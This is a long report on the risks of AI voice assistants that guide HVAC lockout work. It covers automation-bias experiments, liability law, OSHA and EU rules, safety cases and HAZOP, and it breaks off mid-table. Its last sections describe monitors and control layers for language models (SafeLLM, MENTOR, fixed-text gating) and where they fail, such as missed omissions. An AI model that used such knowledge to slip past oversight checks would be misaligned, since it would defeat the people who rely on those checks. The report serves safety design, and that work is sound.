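Telling people to check, the simplest remedy, doesn't seem to work. Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students on the same simulator. She told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must, and taught a third group about errors of commission and omission. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Neither the order to verify nor the prompt had any measurable effect. Students who were taught about errors made fewer errors of commission, following an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students who had the ordinary training. The lesson made no difference to how they handled events that the aid failed to mention. So a line at the foot of each draft warning that AI can make mistakes will probably achieve very little.

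The approver can write down their own answer before seeing the draft. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in a short review of earlier research, reports that this reduces over-reliance on AI advice. For a lockout procedure, the approver would list the unit's energy sources before opening the draft, as the electrician did for the unit with two supplies. The software could keep the draft closed until the approver has entered the list.

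This is the most promising remedy for errors of omission, because it gives the approver something to compare the draft with. If the list shows two supplies and the draft shows one, the difference is obvious. But the list has to come from a source other than the model's documents, or it may contain the same mistake. The tissue experts also had an initial view of each sample and still abandoned 38 correct judgments, so an approver needs to resolve any disagreement by inspecting the unit.

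Showing approvers the source pages helps if the pages make the draft easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when verifying the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A quoted discharge time is easy to verify when it appears beside the manual's table, and an Exelon tool lets engineers compare a quotation with its page in under a minute. A page of fluent reasoning about why the unit has one supply is not easy to verify, and it could make the approver more confident in a wrong draft. Source pages help against errors of commission but not against omissions.

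A contractor can add deliberately faulty drafts to the approver's queue. If 1,000 drafts contain 5 real errors, adding 20 planted ones raises the error rate the approver sees from 0.5% to about 2.5%. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* would have checked more at the higher rate, and people may too. Bainbridge advised against a similar idea, making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because she thought the operator would stop trusting it. An approver who distrusts the drafts might write every procedure from scratch, which would be safe but would remove the reason for buying the tool.

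Planted errors give a more reliable measurement because the contractor knows the right answer. An approver who catches 14 of 20 has a detection rate of about 70%, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The planted errors should include missing steps as well as wrong ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that no reviewer caught were all deletions of information. The contractor's system also needs to block planted drafts from reaching technicians, even if the approver signs them.

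If two approvers each miss half of the 20 errors and their misses are unrelated, 5 errors get through instead of 10. If the second approver signs because the first did, 10 still get through. In Skitka's study, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, but each pair shared one screen and one software aid, and the second student also had multiplication problems to do. That arrangement resembles a supervisor countersigning a procedure at the end of the day. The result isn't evidence against using a second electrician who inspects the unit without having seen the draft or the first approver's notes.

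A truly independent check requires a second full inspection, which would take the same 90 minutes that, on the earlier estimate, AI saves on a lockout procedure. That may be worthwhile for a variable-speed drive or a unit with several supplies. A second AI reviewer would take much less time, and Litvak's results suggest that different models do catch different errors. However, his seven deleted passages are a reason not to rely on one to notice hazards that a procedure leaves out.

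The evidence for limiting the number of approvals is indirect. More checking per draft finds more errors, but a limit also leaves some drafts unchecked unless the contractor delays them or hires another approver. For example, a supervisor might have 30 job plans to approve in a morning and time for 90 lookups. If people had the same detection rates as the AI reviewer, three lookups on every plan would catch 48% of the errors. Nine lookups on each of ten plans would catch every error in those ten, but only a third of all the errors if they were spread evenly across the plans.

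The supervisor would do better with the ten plans only if those plans contained more than 48% of the serious errors. They may well do so if they cover the jobs with live testing, drives or unfamiliar equipment, but somebody has to pick those jobs correctly. The draft plan for the rooftop unit, which omitted the unit's second supply, would have looked like a routine motor replacement.

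## Who is responsible when the technician is the final check

If an approver misses an error in a procedure, the technician on the roof becomes the final check, meaning the last person or device able to stop the error before it causes harm. When the technician misses it too, people ask who was responsible. That can mean four different things:

1. Whose actions caused the injury?
2. Who had a legal duty to prevent it?
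3. Who pays for it?
4. Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

Who caused an accident, who broke the law, who pays and who could have prevented it most cheaply are separate questions, and their answers often differ. A technician who skips a voltage test helps to cause his own injury, but his employer may have broken the law and an insurer may pay. The cheapest prevention might have been a software change by a company he has never dealt with. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the last question prominent in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

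### Two deaths at U.S. Engineering Services

In July 2021 an HVAC technician employed by U.S. Engineering Services, a Kansas City contractor, died in Wichita, Kansas, while working on a rooftop air conditioner that still held energy. FastDOL's *U.S. ENGINEERING SERVICES*, an unofficial copy of federal data, lists three violations and $36,864 in penalties. The company settled the case and paid, and the order became final in November.

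Nine months after that order, on 24 August 2022, another of its technicians, a fourth-year apprentice, died while cleaning a chiller in the mechanical room of a Kansas City school. OSHA's *Federal investigation into fatal 2022 electrocution in Kansas City* (2023) reports that the building's management system had switched off the fan motor, but that nobody had locked or tagged the unit's control switch. Investigators found no lockout equipment and no arc flash protection on site.

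OSHA described the missing lock as a way to ensure that power had drained from the equipment, but a lock keeps the supply off and doesn't discharge the equipment. An employer that reads only the press release could miss this distinction, which matters in both deaths.

The U.S. Department of Labor (2023), of which OSHA is part, proposed penalties of $197,642. The company contested them within weeks. The outcome appears in SafetyRecord's *Inspection #346170038*, another unofficial copy of the federal data:

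| Alleged failure | Proposed, January 2023 | On record after the final order |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged extension cord | $9,116, serious | $16,131, serious |
| No written copy of the lockout procedure | $14,502, serious | $16,131, other than serious |
| No suitable electrical protective equipment | $14,502, serious | $48,393 for three serious items |
| No certified hazard assessment | $79,761, repeat | Not listed |
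| Live parts not switched off, locked or tagged | $79,761, repeat | $16,131, serious |
| Total | $197,642 | $96,786 |

The order became final on 2 August 2024, and OSHA closed the case on 8 June 2026. The total penalty fell by about half, mostly because none of the remaining violations counts as a repeat of the Wichita case. FastDOL's *US ENGINEERING SERVICES* gives the same total but lists eight violations, where SafetyRecord lists seven. Neither source explains the reduction. The six equal penalties look like the result of a negotiation, but that is a guess.

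The early news coverage reported citations that the company later contested. A citation is only an allegation until the employer lets it stand or a review body or court affirms it. KSHB's *OSHA investigation finds KCMO mechanical contracting company failed to prevent 2022 electrocution* carried a statement in which the company called safety a core value and declined further comment because the citations were open to appeal.

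A voltage test might well have saved either technician, but the employer still had a duty to have the equipment switched off and locked out, and the violation for failing to do so remained in the final order. OSHA's rules put these duties on the employer because it decides what training, tools and time a technician gets, including whether an apprentice arrives at a school with the lock needed to lock out equipment.

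Employers can raise a defence called unpreventable employee misconduct, but they generally have to show that they had an adequate work rule, taught it, looked for violations and enforced the rule when they found them. A contractor that gives technicians an assistant and tells them to "always verify" has met the first condition and perhaps the second. If its supervisors never check whether technicians verify, the defence will probably fail.

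### When a court fines the electrician

In Western Australia, licensing law also applies to the individual worker. *Wiring error causes electric shock*, from the state safety regulator Building and Energy, describes an electrician whom a contractor sent to a nearly finished house in 2023. His job included testing the lights, power points and oven. The contractor then declared the work tested and compliant. Almost three months later, a tradesman got a shock when he touched the dishwasher, because someone had swapped the live and earth wires at its socket, which made its metal case live.

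In August 2025 a court fined the electrician A$7,500 for wiring that broke the rules. A month later it fined the contractor A$15,000 for failing to ensure the work was checked, tested and safe. The regulator's executive director said the electrician would easily have found the faults with sufficient tests, and reminded contractors that they are ultimately responsible.

In a later case, an electrician swapped two conductors at a house's meter, which made the taps and pipes live and gave two people shocks. A court fined the electrician A$5,000 in March 2026. Building and Energy's *Electrician fined after wiring error causes electric shocks* mentions no penalty for the contractor.

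So the law can hold both the worker and the employer responsible for the same fault, and in the dishwasher case the employer paid twice as much. The Australian electricians had also endangered other people, but someone who skips a test before touching a wire mainly endangers himself, and if the risk of electrocution doesn't deter him, a fine is unlikely to add much. US federal law requires employees to follow safety rules but does not let OSHA fine them, although a state licensing board may discipline an electrician.

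Neither Australian case involved AI. Even if an assistant had told the first electrician to connect the wires that way, he would probably have been in breach, because the wiring broke the rules and he was required to test it.

### What each party controls and owes in the United States

| Party | What it controls | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | Whether to test, and whether to stop when something looks wrong | Compliance with safety rules; careless conduct may reduce any damages |
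| Employer | Training, tools, schedules, written procedures and the choice of assistant | Compliance with OSHA's rules; workers' compensation, usually whoever was at fault |
| Assistant's developer | The document collection, the instructions to the model, fixed safety rules and what happens when no answer fits | Reasonable care, and possibly a product free of defects |
| Model supplier | The model's general behaviour, its updates and its terms of use | Less settled; more if it helped design the assistant |
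| Equipment manufacturer | Disconnects, bleed resistors, labels and the manual | Safe design and manufacture, and adequate warnings |

Workers' compensation insurance pays an injured employee's medical costs and part of their lost wages, regardless of who was at fault. In exchange, the employee usually gives up the right to sue the employer. The technician can still sue other companies, so a lawyer seeking full damages will turn to the developer and the equipment manufacturer, even if the employer did more to cause the injury. The compensation insurer can often recover its costs from those companies too. Self-employed technicians may not have this insurance.

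OSHA normally has no authority over the developer because the developer doesn't employ the technician. The developer's duty comes mainly from negligence and product liability law. Negligence law has long held that someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable when another person reasonably relies on it and gets hurt. A strict product liability claim would be easier for the technician because he would not have to prove carelessness, but a court would first have to decide whether a spoken instruction is part of a product.

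US courts have treated information differently depending on its form. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product under product liability law. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might count as a product. An assistant that reads out a discharge time is arguably more like a chart than an encyclopedia, though its developer would argue the opposite.

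The limited search of news reports and incident databases mentioned earlier found no court or regulator decision on a physical injury caused by AI advice. It did not cover court records, so one may exist. The nearest ruling concerns a different kind of harm, a teenager's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but only so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so nobody has tested that distinction at trial.

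A technician's training can also make it harder to hold a developer liable. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified HVAC technician claimed that the manufacturer should have warned him that heating refrigerant lines could produce a toxic gas. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because people with his training should already have known of the danger. A developer could make the same argument if its assistant failed to remind a technician to discharge a capacitor. The argument would be less convincing if the assistant had given the wrong discharge time for a particular drive, because general training would not have taught the technician the correct time.

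### Telling users to verify everything

Developers commonly warn that AI can make mistakes and that users must check its answers. Such a warning can serve three purposes, some better than others.

A disclaimer in the contract between developer and contractor can decide which company bears a loss. For example, they can usually agree that the contractor will check the assistant's answers and won't claim for the cost of a repeat visit. But an injured technician isn't normally a party to that contract, and American courts are generally unwilling to let a seller's disclaimer defeat an otherwise valid product claim for bodily injury. A negligence claim, however, may depend on whether it was reasonable for the technician to rely on the assistant.

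"Verify everything" is a weak safety warning. In the simulator experiments described earlier, neither an order to verify nor a constant on-screen prompt measurably reduced errors. It also doesn't specify what to check or how. A technician can act on a more specific warning, such as "Wait five minutes, then measure the DC voltage between these two terminals."

The disclaimer may also conflict with the way the developer sells the product. If a salesperson promises that technicians no longer need to walk back to the truck for the manual, a court may doubt that the developer expected them to check the manual for every answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a fare refund, and the airline argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument because it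 saw no reason why he should have known to trust one part of the site over another. The comparison is limited, since a licensed technician has more reason to be sceptical than an airline passenger.

### The law in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes it easier for an injured person to claim against a software company. It explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

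Several of its rules bear directly on a maintenance assistant:

- The developer is liable for a defective component that it integrates, and the component's maker can be liable too. The model supplier could therefore be a defendant if its model made the assistant defective.
- A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A contractor that builds its own assistant could take on the developer's liability.
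- When judging defectiveness, courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and, if the product's purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. A developer that sells an assistant as protection against missed safety steps raises the standard it has to meet.
- A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, such as logs. If the developer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the developer can rebut this.
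- No contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person. A disclaimer may still affect what safety a user could expect, but it can't remove the right to claim.

A contractor that makes large changes to a bought assistant may also become its manufacturer. Loading a few hundred manuals probably wouldn't count as a large change if the developer designed the product for that. Removing the rule that makes the assistant prompt the technician for a voltage reading might, because the removal could create a danger the developer never assessed.

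The EU Product Liability Directive leaves open whether a wrong spoken instruction is a software defect or bad information. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, but information such as media content and e-books is not a product. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) likewise says the Directive does not cover services or mere digital content.

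The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case in 2021, under the old directive. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag*, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

A wrong discharge time from an assistant would resemble that mistake, except that the software would have produced it by choosing the wrong passage or misreading the question. The technician's lawyer and the developer would dispute whether this was a malfunction or content. The technician, arguing that it was a malfunction, probably has the better case when software composes an answer for one particular job, but the rules are too new for any court to have settled the point.

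Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and many seemed likely to be late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted two states that had finished (Hungary and Croatia), 12 that had started and 13 that had reported no significant progress. Germany published its Act on 27 October, apparently after that count. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson, though its government expected to meet the deadline. In a country that is late, an injured technician may have to rely on older national law, because a directive does not normally create duties between private parties until a state implements it.

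National versions also differ in ways that matter for maintenance. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will be able to order disclosure from companies outside the lawsuit, including software suppliers. The final Act omits the protection for repair and maintenance businesses that the upper house of parliament had proposed. A German contractor could therefore be ordered to hand over its AI assistant's logs even if a technician sues only the developer.

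The United Kingdom has not made the same change. Its Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products and expects to report in late 2027. Northern Ireland, however, has to follow the EU rules.

The employer still has its own duties when the technician is the final check. Under the EU's framework directive on workplace safety, in force since 1989, workers must look after their own safety, but this does not affect the employer's responsibility.

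### Would a maintenance assistant count as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A trainee who says "yes" after each spoken step is unlikely to meet that standard.

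The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties. For the uses on the Act's own list, they apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products under other EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

Whether an assistant is high-risk depends on what the contractor uses it for. The classifications below are a reading of the Act's text and not decisions by a regulator:

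| Use | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding manual pages for a rooftop unit | Probably not | The use is not on the Act's list, and the software has no safety function in the machine |
| Talking a technician through a motor replacement | Probably not | The same reasons apply, even though a wrong step can kill |
| Deciding when a machine's door interlock may release | Possibly | The software performs a safety function, so the answer depends on the machinery rules |
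| Acting as a safety component in running a public electricity or heating network | Generally yes | The list covers critical infrastructure |
| Using the assistant's logs to rate technicians | Generally yes | The list covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers |

If a contractor used AI to tell technicians when a 650-volt drive is safe to touch, the human-oversight rule would not apply, but it would apply if the contractor used AI to score how quickly they work (second and fifth rows). This is because the Act's list is organised by use, and ordinary building maintenance isn't on it. A developer can still follow the oversight rule voluntarily, and a contractor can require that in its contract.

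The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers machines and their safety components, including software that performs a safety function. An assistant that only gives spoken guidance is probably outside it. The Regulation mainly affects this work by requiring equipment manufacturers to provide ways to isolate a machine from its energy sources and safely release any remaining energy. Technicians should therefore be able to lock out and discharge new equipment, but the Regulation won't change units already installed.

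### The moral crumple zone

The law may divide responsibility among several companies while everyone else blames the technician. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in that position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the moral and legal blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and diverts attention from the people who designed and managed it.

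One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, and the operators had made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor vessel, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a pipe that later clogged and helped start the accident.

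Elish objects that accounts of the operators' mistakes leave out the people who decided what the operators could see and do. She does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong. She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

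An accident report can have the same effect in maintenance. "Failed to test for absence of voltage" is true and looks like a complete explanation, but if the investigation stops there, the developer has no reason to correct the assistant's answer.

### The case for undivided responsibility

Opponents of holding the developer partly responsible think the person about to touch the conductor should treat their safety as entirely their own responsibility. The trade already works this way in part. Each worker fits a personal lock instead of relying on a colleague's, and nobody treats a circuit as dead just because someone else said it was. If technicians think the developer shares responsibility for the assistant's answer, they may feel it also shares responsibility for testing the circuit, and test less often.

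Their argument is strongest where the technician has real control. A technician with a working meter can find out within a minute whether a terminal is live, whatever the assistant said, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could not see the water level.

Some experimental evidence supports holding people accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and automation bias* that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But the experiment did not test whether they would have checked less if somebody else had been accountable too. A technician can be fully responsible for testing while the developer is fully responsible for its instructions, much as the Australian court fined both the electrician and the contractor.

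The argument also depends on more blame giving the technician more reason to test. The risk of electrocution is already a very strong reason, and people still skip the test because they are tired, hurried or sure the power is off. A wrong answer puts the developer in no physical danger, so liability may affect its behaviour more than the technician's.

### A wrong discharge time and a skipped test

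Suppose a technician has locked out a unit with a variable-speed drive. The manual requires a five-minute wait and a DC measurement, but the assistant says to discharge the drive through a resistor for five seconds, which suits a small run capacitor. As calculated earlier, this leaves about 574 volts on the bus. The technician skips the measurement, touches a terminal and burns a hand badly.

The assistant's wrong instruction and the technician's failure to test both caused the injury. The bus would probably have been dead if the instruction had been right, and the technician would have found the voltage by testing. The employer had a duty to provide a procedure, training and a suitable meter, the technician had a duty to test, and the developer had at least a duty of reasonable care. In the United States, workers' compensation would normally pay first, and the technician could then sue the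 developer.

How much the developer pays could depend heavily on where the injury happens. Suppose the full loss is 1 million in local currency, and a court attributes 40% of the fault to the technician, 30% to the employer and 30% to the developer. In an American state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would owe 300,000. In a few states the technician would recover nothing, because any fault by the injured person generally bars a negligence claim. Under the EU Directive, the court may reduce the developer's liability because of the technician's fault but not because of the employer's. The developer could therefore owe 600,000, though it might recover part of that from the employer under national law.

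A drive can stay charged for more than one reason, so the question of how to prevent a shock most easily has two answers. Suppose technicians do 50,000 drive jobs a year with this assistant. It gives the wrong discharge time on 1% of them, a bleed resistor has failed on another 0.1%, and technicians skip the voltage test on 5% of jobs, whether or not either problem is present. These figures are invented for illustration.

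| Change | Jobs a year on which someone reaches for a charged drive |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Technicians skip the test half as often | 13.75 |
| The developer fixes the discharge answer | 2.5 |
| Both | 1.25 |

The developer can remove most of the danger with one correction, perhaps a fixed rule that takes discharge times only from the drive's own manual. Testing every drive, at two minutes a job, takes technicians about 1,670 hours a year. Judged only by the work involved, the developer is better placed to prevent the wrong instruction. But even if the assistant never makes another mistake, the technician still needs to test each drive with a meter, because the developer can't detect a failed bleed resistor in a particular cabinet.

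Elish's argument fits this injury best if the technician had little chance to check. An apprentice whose firm had told him to follow the assistant, and whose tester read only AC, would take the blame for decisions by his employer and the developer. An experienced technician who had a DC meter and knew that drives hold a charge would bear much more responsibility. The instruction would be just as wrong in both cases, and the developer would have the same reason to correct it.

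Suppose the technician does test, finds 574 volts and is unhurt. The developer needs to hear about the incident, because the next person may skip the measurement. If the firm usually responds by asking what the technician did wrong, he will probably keep quiet, and the assistant will give the next technician the same answer.

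## How to assure an assistant before and during use

Contractors need to look for errors in an assistant's instructions both before technicians rely on it and for as long as they use it. Otherwise they may find an error only by luck, as when a technician follows the assistant's discharge instructions and then measures 574 volts on the drive. High-hazard industries organise this work as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning.

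A safety case can also be an empty exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the work as box-ticking. One protection is to write beside each claim what result would show it to be false.

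### A safety case for replacing a fan motor

Suppose a contractor wants a voice assistant to guide technicians through replacing the condenser fan motor on rooftop units. The assurance case starts by limiting who may use the assistant and for what.

| | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Qualified persons who have done the job with the assistant on a training rig | Trainees working alone |
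| Equipment | Four listed models with single-speed fans, and only units with an approved lockout procedure | Variable-speed drives, and any unit whose supplies nobody has traced |
| Tasks | Isolating the unit, replacing the fan motor and capacitor, and a test run with the covers on | Live measurements to find a fault, and work on refrigerant or gas |

These limits exclude live fault-finding, which may be where technicians most want help. The contractor could write a separate case for it later, but it would be much harder to make, because the lock is off and a wrong instruction can lead a technician to touch a live terminal.

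The top claim is that a permitted technician who uses the assistant for this job is at no greater risk of serious injury than one who uses the approved printed procedure, and that no single wrong answer can by itself expose the technician to hazardous energy. Five sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would show it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives isolation steps only in the approved words and order | Inspection of the software, and automated tests | One missing or altered step |
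| It withholds the motor instructions until the technician has entered valid voltage readings | Tests with missing, old and impossible readings | One early release |
| It stops when the unit, task or report is outside the limits | Tests with wrong model numbers and unexpected reports | A repair step for an excluded unit |
| A technician who gets a wrong answer finds the danger before touching a conductor | Trials on a de-energised rig, with wrong answers planted | A technician touches a conductor that the rig counts as live |
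| The contractor learns of errors and acts on them | Near-miss reports, log checks and a practice withdrawal | A known error that is still in use a week later |

The fourth sub-claim, about wrong answers, is the most important. Without it, the case would depend on the assistant never making a dangerous mistake, which no amount of testing can prove. If the assistant names the wrong switch, the technician should still measure 480 volts at the contactor and stop before getting hurt. This works only if the meter, the test points and the expected readings come from somewhere other than the language model.

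### What could go wrong with each instruction

A contractor can use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, to find the errors worth testing. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand trace it to work at the chemical company ICI in 1963. A small team takes each part of a process and applies a list of guide words, such as "no", "more" or "early", to prompt ideas about how it could deviate from what the designers intended. For each deviation, the team records the causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any action to take.

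The method also works on written procedures. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA)*, emphasize that the aim is to find out what happens when people don't follow the procedure, even if the procedure is perfect. They estimate that people make mistakes in following a procedure more than 1 time in 100, rising to about 1 in 10 per task when they are tired, out of practice or in a hurry. At the higher rate, a job with three such tasks would contain at least one mistake about 27% of the time. Bridges and Clark are consultants who do these studies, and their figures come from process plants, so the rates for rooftop work could be quite different.

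Five guide words suit spoken instructions: omitted, too early, wrong unit, wrong value and misunderstood. Here are completed rows for the first four:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Discharge the capacitor" is omitted | The model answers from the motor chapter, which doesn't mention the capacitor | A shock from up to 523 volts, and perhaps a fall | The step is in the fixed text, and the program requires a DC reading before it continues | Ask for the motor steps straight after lockout, in 50 different wordings |
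| "Disconnect the motor wires" comes too early | The technician says "done" about the lock, and the software records the voltage test as done | Contact with 480 volts if the switch is the wrong one | The program accepts readings but never "done" | Answer every question with "done", "yep" or silence |
| "Lock the disconnect" refers to the wrong unit | The software mishears the unit number, or still has the last job's unit on record | The lock is on one unit while the technician opens another | The technician scans the nameplate, then tests at the point of work | Say one unit number and scan another; swap two switch labels on the rig |
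| The discharge time has the wrong value | The unit now has a variable-speed drive, but the records show a single-speed fan | Several hundred volts remain on the bus | The assistant stops if the technician reports a drive, and the approved text requires a look for one before work starts | Describe a drive without using the word, for example as "a grey box with a keypad" |

Misunderstood instructions are the hardest to design out, because the instruction itself can be correct. If the assistant tells the technician to test at the contactor, the technician may put the probes on the motor side, where the readings can be zero on a live unit. A better instruction is "test the terminals where the supply wires enter the contactor", with a photograph on the phone. To check that this works, the contractor should set up a rig with the contactor open and the disconnect switch closed, and watch where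 technicians put the probes.

With twelve instructions and five guide words, the team has 60 combinations to consider, which takes five hours at five minutes each. Haugen and Rausand recommend limiting each session to two hours, so the team needs three meetings. They also recommend a leader with no responsibility for the system, which rules out the vendor's project manager. The team needs at least one technician who does this job regularly.

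Bridges and Clark report that 66% of 47 major process accidents occurred during non-routine operations such as start-up and maintenance, yet most hazard studies focus on normal running. In this job, the corresponding steps are the test run and the second lockout, so the team should go through the instructions for those steps separately and not assume that the first lockout covers them.

A HAZOP finds only what the team thinks of. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that the method depends on the leader's skill and the team's knowledge, and that it needs changes to cover hazards other than process hazards. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) adds that the results are doubtful when the boundary of the study is vague, and that the number of combinations can become unmanageable. Both problems are good reasons to study one job on four models before attempting HVAC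 maintenance as a whole.

### Designs that limit the model

The contractor can prove much more about the isolation steps if the language model doesn't compose them. A qualified person writes and approves the text, and the speech software reads it word for word. The model can still answer questions such as "Which one's the contactor?", but it can't shorten or reorder the steps. Fixed text can also be wrong. If an approved procedure misses a second supply, every technician hears the same error. But the contractor can correct it once for everyone, whereas a model might make the mistake only in certain conversations.

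An ordinary program then controls when the assistant gives the next instruction. It holds back the motor steps until it has all eight readings from the voltage test, and it rejects a zero from the known live source or any reading from an hour ago. When the technician restores power for the test run, the program deletes the readings, so the technician must take a new set before looking inside the cabinet again. Neubauer and colleagues recommend setting safety limits outside the model, and this is one way to do it.

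CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, applies a similar rule to its detectors. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains that a detector may move to its next operating mode only once staff have established the safety conditions for that mode. CERN also has hardwired interlocks that cut the power if cooling fails. On the roof, the program can only withhold the assistant's spoken guidance. It can't stop a technician who has replaced fifty fan motors from carrying on without that guidance.

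Refusing work outside the limits should also depend on the language model as little as possible. Ordinary software can compare the scanned nameplate with the list of approved equipment models. It can't check a technician's spoken descriptions in the same way, and the language models in the flowchart tests often responded to reports the flowchart didn't cover with a step that didn't fit. A partial remedy is to stop the guidance whenever the technician says a listed word, such as "drive", "second", "burnt" or "gas", whatever the model would have answered. This will cause some false alarms, for example when the technician says "give me a second".

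When the assistant stops, it should transfer the call to a person and pass on the unit's details and the readings so far. That person should treat the unit as live until the technician repeats the test. If nobody answers, the technician should leave the unit locked and wait. Technicians won't do that on a hot day with an angry customer unless the contractor has told them beforehand that they won't lose money by waiting.

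*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists safeguards that don't require estimating probabilities, including designs that fail safely and compartments that stop damage from spreading. For this assistant, failing safely means that a lost connection or flat battery leaves the recorded status as "live". A compartment would keep the part that answers questions about motors from changing that status.

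### What SafeLLM and MENTOR check

SafeLLM is a monitor for offshore wind maintenance that checks a model's answer after the model has written it (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, *SAFELLM*, 2024). It converts each sentence into a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. If a sentence is too close to an entry in a dictionary of unsafe sentences, the software alerts the maintenance manager. To catch invented content, the design also has the model answer the same question several times and flags any answer that differs too much from the rest.

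Walker and colleagues wanted to use repair records from a real wind farm, but entries such as "Work in A4" were too vague. Instead, they had ChatGPT-4 write safe and unsafe sentences in ten categories and treated its labels as correct. The dictionary check sorted 62.5% to 92.5% of the sentences correctly, depending on the category, with one distance measure and 50% to 85% with another. Guessing would get about 50%. They tried many thresholds on the same sentences and reported the best one for each category, so accuracy on new sentences would probably be lower. The size of the test is also unclear, because the paper gives 20 sentences per category but no result out of 20 can equal 92.5%. For the repeated-answer check, they gave an example with one odd sentence out of ten but no accuracy figure.

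The dictionary works for sentences that are unsafe anywhere, such as ChatGPT's example that work on a gearbox needs no fall protection. But "Disconnect the motor wires" is safe after the voltage test and may be fatal before it, and its distance from the dictionary is the same in both cases. If the assistant omits the discharge step, there is no sentence to compare. Repeating the question doesn't help either when the model makes the same mistake every time, a weakness that Walker and colleagues acknowledge in a similar method. *Using Large Language Models to Recommend Repair Actions for Offshore Wind Maintenance*, an earlier poster on the project by Walker, Rothon and colleagues, suggests that further development could reduce reliance on people, but the published tests don't come close to justifying that.

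*MENTOR* checks the order of steps, which is closer to what lockout requires. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) designed it for AI agents that act by calling software tools, for example to book a business trip under company rules. A language model first translates the written manual into formal rules. From these, MENTOR works out which calls are forbidden at each point and which would advance the task. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary software allows or blocks it and suggests what to do next.

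One of their rules forbids booking travel on a route until the agent has checked the distance for that route. A rule for the fan motor could have the same form:

¬touch_wires(u) W tested_dead(u)

Here u is a particular unit, ¬ means "not" and W means "until". The assistant may not give any instruction that puts the technician's hands on unit u's wires until there is a voltage test for unit u, and a test of the unit next to it doesn't count. But after one test the rule is satisfied forever, even if the technician later restores power. The second lockout needs another rule:

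G(power_restored(u) → (¬touch_wires(u) W tested_dead(u)))

G means "always", so each time the power comes back, the ban returns until there is a new test. Someone translating a manual could easily write only the first rule, and the software would enforce it exactly as written. Anand and colleagues accept that their translation process isn't guaranteed to capture every requirement. For a dozen isolation steps, a qualified person and a programmer could write the rules by hand and check them line by line.

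Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on office-type work, including travel, retail, banking and healthcare administration. They mainly measured the share of tasks that an agent completed in line with the rules on all five attempts.

| Model and type of task | Without MENTOR | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|
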